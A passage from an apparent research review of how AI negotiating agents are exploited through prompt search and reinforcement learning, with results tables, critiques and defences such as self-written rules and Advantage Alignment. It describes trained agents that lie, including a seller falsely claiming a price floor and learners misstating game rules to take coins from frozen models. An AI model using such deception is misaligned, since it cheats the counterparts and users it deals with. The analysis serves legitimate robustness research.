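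The program's sentences also cost the agents money. All 13 models in the main comparison, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, captured 1 to 6 points less surplus when the program's tone reflected its real attitude than when its tone revealed nothing about it. When the researchers removed the sentences, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each got about 4 points more from their completed deals. A friendly or pressing tone thus leads many models to negotiate worse, and an opponent can adopt one without practice.

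### Rules written from lost games

The games that expose a weakness can also help to repair it. Wang and colleagues collected the games in which a target ended with a negative surplus. In the auction, where a negative surplus isn't possible, they collected the games in which the opponent earned at least 25. They gave the transcripts to the target's own model and asked it to summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then put the list at the top of the target's prompt, without changing the model's weights, and had the hardened target play the same opponent again.

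| Target in ultimatum bargaining | Surplus without rules | Surplus with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

With only a page of advice from the model that had just been cheated, all six targets went from an average loss to an average gain. Average results also became positive in the trade and the provision-point game, and in the auction the opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any game. This suggests that the models could recognise these tricks once prompted to look.

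However, the rules didn't restore an even split, which would give each side 20. The targets must have been getting close to that before the search, but with the rules they got between 1.6 and 9.3. Either they now refused many deals they could have improved, or they still gave away most of the surplus in the deals they made. The published averages don't show which, and the difference matters to a user because a target that refuses everything suspicious also earns close to zero.

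The test also reverses the roles. The target's rules came from this opponent's winning games, and the opponent could no longer change, so the target was now the one adapted to a fixed adversary. Its improvement therefore has the same limitation as the opponent's original gain. The rules may protect against fake officials in general, or only against the tricks in those transcripts.

A real opponent would get a copy of the hardened agent, including its rules, and search again. Wang and colleagues report, in one sentence of their conclusion, preliminary evidence that hardened agents still do well against newly optimised opponents in most settings but need further rounds of attack and repair in a minority of cases. They give no figures and don't name the cases. The new searches presumably covered a few dozen prompts each, like the old ones. An opponent with more money at stake could run far longer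 searches or train its own model against the hardened agent.

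## Opponents trained by reinforcement learning against frozen models

Reinforcement learning changes the opponent's weights over thousands of scored games against a frozen model, whereas automated search changes only the opponent's prompt. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers and sellers this way but never played them against a different model. A similar experiment did test its trained buyer against a different model.

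### How the training scores a deal

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer to haggle over Amazon products. The buyer and its frozen seller both started as copies of the open model Qwen3-30B. In each round of training, the buyer attempted 64 products eight times each, and the training favoured replies from attempts that scored better than the others at the same product. Sixty rounds come to about 30,700 negotiations, each with at most six messages from the buyer.

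The reward for a completed purchase is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost. When the budget exceeds the cost, this is the buyer's share of the agreement zone. One test product was a cologne that cost the seller $23.24, with a buyer's budget of $56. Paying $30 scores 0.79, and paying the full $56 scores 0.

Walking away or running out of messages also scores 0. An offer above the budget or a reply in the wrong format ends the game at once and scores −1, which cancels out the best possible deal. If the budget is below the seller's cost, there is no agreement zone and any deal scores −1.

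The software also intercepted any seller reply that broke the seller's cost limit, so the buyer could win the whole bargaining zone but could never learn to make the seller accept a loss. Wang and colleagues' prompt search made its largest gains by getting sellers to accept losses, so the training results do not cover one of the most expensive known weaknesses.

### From low bids to deadlock and back

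The buyer's behaviour changed in four stages. At first it opened close to its budget, but over the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and its share of the zone rose. Overspending almost disappeared within the first few rounds. Between rounds 12 and 20, its opening bids fell so low that sellers refused them, talks dragged on and more of them failed. From then until round 30, it raised its opening bids slightly and closed more deals. After round 30, it lowered its opening bids again, but about 90 percent of talks still ended in a deal.

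Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to persuasion, but they did not test this by removing the messages, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did with their own trained agents. The published messages are short and ordinary. In the cologne sale, the trained buyer bid $10, then $25, then $30, which it called its best offer, and the seller accepted.

The untrained buyer opened the same negotiation at $50. The seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum budget. When the trained buyer opened at $10, the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The seller's costs were the same in both sales, so the lower opening bid alone seems to have lowered its first quote by $30.

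### The transfer test against GPT-5.4

The researchers then had the trained buyer negotiate with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, over new products. Neither GPT-5.4 nor these products had been part of the buyer's training. The table compares it with buyers that had not been trained against either seller. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all used reasoning.

| Buyer | Score against training seller | Deals (%) | Score against GPT-5.4 | Deals (%) |
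|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 92.0 | 0.408 | 75.0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | 73.4 | −0.274 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8 | 0.182 | 91.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.342 | 91.2 | 0.106 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.324 | 91.8 | 0.122 | 92.6 |

The trained buyer's score fell by almost half when it switched from its training seller to GPT-5.4. The three buyers from other companies, which had not trained against the training seller, also scored 55 to 69 percent lower with GPT-5.4, because it is a tougher seller. The trained buyer's drop therefore doesn't mean that half of its skill was specific to the training seller.

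A better measure is how much training improved the buyer's results against each seller. The gain was 0.75 against the training seller and 0.68 against GPT-5.4, so about nine tenths of it seems to have carried over. But much of this gain came from learning to stay within budget, which requires no knowledge of any seller. The untrained buyer bid above its budget in 10 percent of games against the training seller and 32 percent against GPT-5.4. Without the penalties for those bids, the gains are roughly 0.65 and 0.36, so a little over half carried over. The trained buyer's lead over GPT-5.4 as a buyer shrank by a similar proportion, from 0.36 against the training seller to 0.23 against GPT-5.4.

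The trained buyer's deal rate fell by 17 percentage points when it faced GPT-5.4 instead of the training seller, while the other companies' models closed almost exactly as many deals with either seller. The trained buyer's opening bids may have been as low as the training seller would tolerate and too low for GPT-5.4. If it had kept closing 92 percent of its talks on the same terms, it would have scored about 0.50 instead of 0.41. By this estimate, changing sellers lowered its score by around a tenth of the agreement zone. Confirming this would require training a second buyer against GPT-5.4 and comparing the two.

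One of the published figures for this test must be wrong. The trained buyer's overall score and its average share in completed deals are both given as 0.408, but the overall score should be lower because it counts failed talks as zero. If 0.408 is the average for completed deals, the overall score is about 0.31. GPT-5.4's overall score would then be about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

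### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

A further test again used Qwen3-30B as the seller, but added a paragraph to its prompt telling it to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. GPT-5.4's scores against the last two sellers differ between the paper's main text and appendix, so the table shows both.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 | Untrained buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
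| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 or 0.227 | −0.158 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 or 0.026 | −0.369 |

Liu and colleagues argue that general-purpose models lose to the begging seller because of "artificial empathy". But begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.02, less than it lowered the trained buyer's. Insults and refusals lowered both scores far more.

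The unyielding seller exposed a weakness that a seller can exploit without training. Against it, the untrained buyer bid above its budget in 37 percent of games, compared with 10 percent against the ordinary seller. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 16 to 52 percent. The test ended when a buyer bid above its budget, but a real seller could have accepted the bid. GPT-5.4 never bid above its budget, so the weakness is common but not universal.

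The trained buyer still got a deal in 40 percent of games with the unyielding seller, while no other buyer exceeded 8 percent. Of the study's results, this one seems most likely to reflect knowledge of a particular model. Thousands of games against Qwen3-30B may have taught the buyer how to make that model give in despite its instructions. An unyielding GPT-5.4 seller would have been a useful comparison.

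### A transferable strategy or a shared habit of conceding

Liu and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5.4 results that their buyer learned transferable strategies, not patterns specific to Qwen3-30B, the seller it trained against. The results do rule out a trick that works only on Qwen3-30B, but they are equally consistent with both models conceding too much to a buyer who opens very low and raises its offer slowly. In that case, the strategy might not work against sellers without this weakness.

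Results from agents that never practised strongly support the second explanation. A high opening price influenced every buyer that Takenami and colleagues tested, and o3 won Bergemann and colleagues' tournament with extreme openings and controlled concessions. The trained buyer learned much the same approach. An important missing control is therefore the untrained buyer with one added instruction to open at about a fifth of its budget and concede in small steps. If that buyer had scored close to 0.4 against GPT-5.4, the 30,700 practice games would have added very little.

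The deadlock during training suggests that the later training rounds were useful. The buyer had discovered low opening bids by round 12 but needed many more rounds to learn to use them without losing the deal. A handwritten instruction to bid low could run into the same problem. However, the buyer's lower deal rate with GPT-5.4 suggests that part of what it learned in those later rounds worked only against the seller it trained with.

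Two sellers are also a small sample. Testing the strategy against an experienced human, or a counterpart that follows fixed formulas like the one in TERMS-Bench, would show whether it still works on opponents without the habit.

### Sellers trained against the trained buyer

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the same team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-30B seller against the buyer it had trained earlier. The seller had one item and three possible buyers, all frozen copies of that buyer saved after round 60 of its training. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to choose how to divide them.

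Its reward was

R = (P − C) / (L − C)

where L is the item's list price, with a maximum of 1. Failing to sell scored 0, and quoting a price below cost or breaking another rule scored −1. The score is a share of the margin at list price, which can differ from a share of the agreement zone because a buyer's budget may be above or below the list price.

In the first 12 training steps, the seller mainly learned to stop offering prices below its cost, which it had done in about a quarter of games. It then learned to close more deals, though at prices barely above cost. It did not learn to find the buyer with the largest budget and hold out for a high price until after step 30.

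The trained seller quoted the list price to several buyers to see who would raise their bid. One item was a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained seller spoke to only one buyer and accepted $19. The trained seller told one buyer it could not accept less than the list price and then accepted $32.50 from that buyer. The claim was false, but a seller could think of it without practice.

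The table shows the results on new products, first in the market used for training and then in a changed market with unfamiliar buyers.

| Seller | Training market | Changed market |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | −0.151 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.123 | 0.400 |

The trained seller's score hardly fell, but this is limited evidence of transfer because the buyers meant to be unfamiliar were closely related to the one it had trained against. Each was a version of the same buyer, saved after round 50, 60 or 70 of a single training run, and the seller had trained against the round 60 version. With five buyers drawn at random from these versions, about 87 percent of the games included at least one exact copy of the training opponent. By round 50 the buyer had also been in the last of its four training stages for some time, so the versions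 probably bargained in similar ways.

The changed market therefore mostly tested whether the seller could handle new conditions. It had five buyers instead of three, nine messages instead of seven, and a different spread of budgets. The buyers' opening bids also became informative about their budgets. In training, the software fixed every opening bid at 25 to 30 percent of the list price, whatever the buyer could afford. In the changed market, the buyers chose their own opening bids, and the richest buyer made the highest one 64 percent of the time.

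These changes more than tripled GPT-5.1's score and cut the trained seller's lead over it from 0.46 to 0.14, although the buyers were almost the same. Much of the original lead must have come from familiarity with an unusual market, the scenario confound described in the first section. In the changed market, the trained seller's deal rate fell from 83 to 71 percent, while GPT-5.1's rose from 68 to 95 percent. Liu and colleagues call the trained seller's decline "strategic selectivity". It could equally mean that the seller was still bargaining for the market it had trained in, much as the trained buyer lost deals when it met GPT-5.4.

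Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, gave the seller three similar products, such as video recorders, and three buyers who would each buy at most one. Selling a buyer the wrong product now reduced the seller's possible profit, because that buyer then left the market. The reward was the total profit on all three products divided by the profit from selling each at its list price, with the same penalty of −1 for breaking a rule.

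The trained seller scored 0.407, while its untrained version scored −0.329. More than half of that improvement came from following the rules, which the untrained version broke in 43 percent of games and the trained one in 1.3 percent. Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model and the best of the others, scored 0.379 with no previous games against these buyers. The trained seller had practiced against the same buyers and led by only 0.028.

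The researchers also tested the trained seller in six changed markets. Some had more buyers or more products, one sold only musical instruments, and in two others the buyers' valuations were correlated. The trained seller's lead over the best unprepared model grew to between 0.089 and 0.135, so its skill at matching products to buyers survived changes in the market. These tests give little evidence about other opponents, because all six markets again used buyers from rounds 50, 60 and 70. Neither seller study tested the trained seller against buyers running on a different model, although the buyer study had done a similar test with GPT-5.4.

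The seller studies show that a trained negotiator can itself be exploited. The April buyer had taken most of the surplus from the seller it trained against. After it was frozen, a new seller trained against it, and the buyer gave up an average of 70 percent of the list-price margin in the deals they made.

### Practice that lowered the opponent's share

Training against a frozen model doesn't always produce a greedier opponent. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. They first trained the models to imitate selected negotiations that language models had played against copies of themselves, then used reinforcement learning against a frozen frontier model.

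Imitation, which involved no practice against the frozen model, roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Practice against the frozen model then restored the number of deals but reversed part of the gain in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance and so trained the models to close deals.

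Imitation also made the models' share vary less between cheap and expensive goods, even against opponents absent from training. The models had apparently learned to set prices in proportion to an item's value, which helps against any counterpart.

### Learning to lie about the rules

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes agents that learned to exploit a fixed model in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values every coin at 10, and the other values every coin at 1. The players each send one message and then state, at the same time, how many coins they want. A player who claims p coins while the other claims q receives

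10 × p / max(10, p + q)

coins. If both claim all ten, they get five each. After every round, both players see the hands and the claims.

The best joint plan is for the players to reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to whoever values them more. If each player holds the winning hand half the time, the rules imply the following average payoffs per round.

| Behaviour | First player | Second player |
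|---|---|---|
| Both honest and generous | 50 | 50 |
| Both claim everything | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| First claims everything, second is generous | 52.5 | 25 |
| First also lies about its hand and second believes it | 55 | 0 |

An exploiter gains at most 5 points per round over honest play, while its victim can lose all 50.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps it began to earn more at the larger model's expense, and the gap kept growing. A second learner needed about 150 steps to start exploiting GPT-5 nano. Each run took roughly 56 hours on a single GPU, and the GPT-5 nano run also cost about $300 in access fees. The paper shows the size of the gains only in charts. The GPT-OSS-120B result is an average of three runs, and the GPT-5 nano result comes from one.

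In the published examples, both learners used the same lie. A learner holding scissors told a target holding rock that scissors beat rock and that the learner should therefore get the coins, and the target accepted this. GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether scissors beat rock.

Two learners, trained separately against different targets, came to misstate the rules, as Wang and colleagues' prompt search had done. This points to a general weakness, but both targets are OpenAI models run with low reasoning effort, which may explain why they failed to check such a simple claim. The researchers didn't test either learner on the other's target, so the amount of transfer is unknown. A person could have tried this lie on the first attempt, and nobody measured how often it would have worked without training.

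### An agent that makes cooperation the best reply

The same researchers also trained an agent that an opponent could practise against without learning to exploit it. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce one. When two copies of a model trained together, each for its own reward, both learned to claim everything and earned 27.5 each. When the researchers rewarded both for the combined total, the agents became generous and earned almost 50 each. But against greedy agents, the generous agents earned 17.5 while the greedy ones earned 50.6.

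The solution was a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how training credits each move. In reinforcement learning, a move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training reinforces a move according to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the other player's advantages, the sum covers all earlier rounds k, γ gives recent rounds more weight and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well lately, the sum is positive, and training reinforces moves that help the other player. If it has done badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces moves that hurt the other player. The agent needs the other side's rewards only during training.

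The resulting agent's strategy resembles tit-for-tat. It shares with players who share, claims everything after the other player does, and returns to sharing when the other player does. When two such agents played each other, they earned 41.6 each on average. A greedy agent earned 30.0 against the reciprocal agent's 26.2, far less than the 50.6 it earned against the cooperators. The reciprocal agent was not entirely fair to the cooperators, earning 44.9 to their 37.1.

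The researchers then froze the reciprocal agent and trained a new opponent against it, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. Across eight runs, the opponent learned to cooperate. However long it trains, it will mainly learn that cheating loses more points than it gains. By lying successfully in a round where it values the coins at 1, the opponent can gain 10 points. But if the other player then responds by claiming everything, the opponent can expect 27.5 points in the next round instead of 50. Cheating increases the opponent's total only in the last round, when the other player can no longer punish it.

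Most sales lack the conditions that make reciprocity work. In Trust-and-Split, every lie is revealed at the end of the round and the same players meet again, while the buyer of a used chair may never learn what the seller would have accepted and may never deal with that seller again. Reciprocity seems better suited to dealing with long-term suppliers than to one-off purchases. An agent using it would also need a way to recognise an opponent that returns under another name.

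The training was unreliable too. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the simpler prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split.
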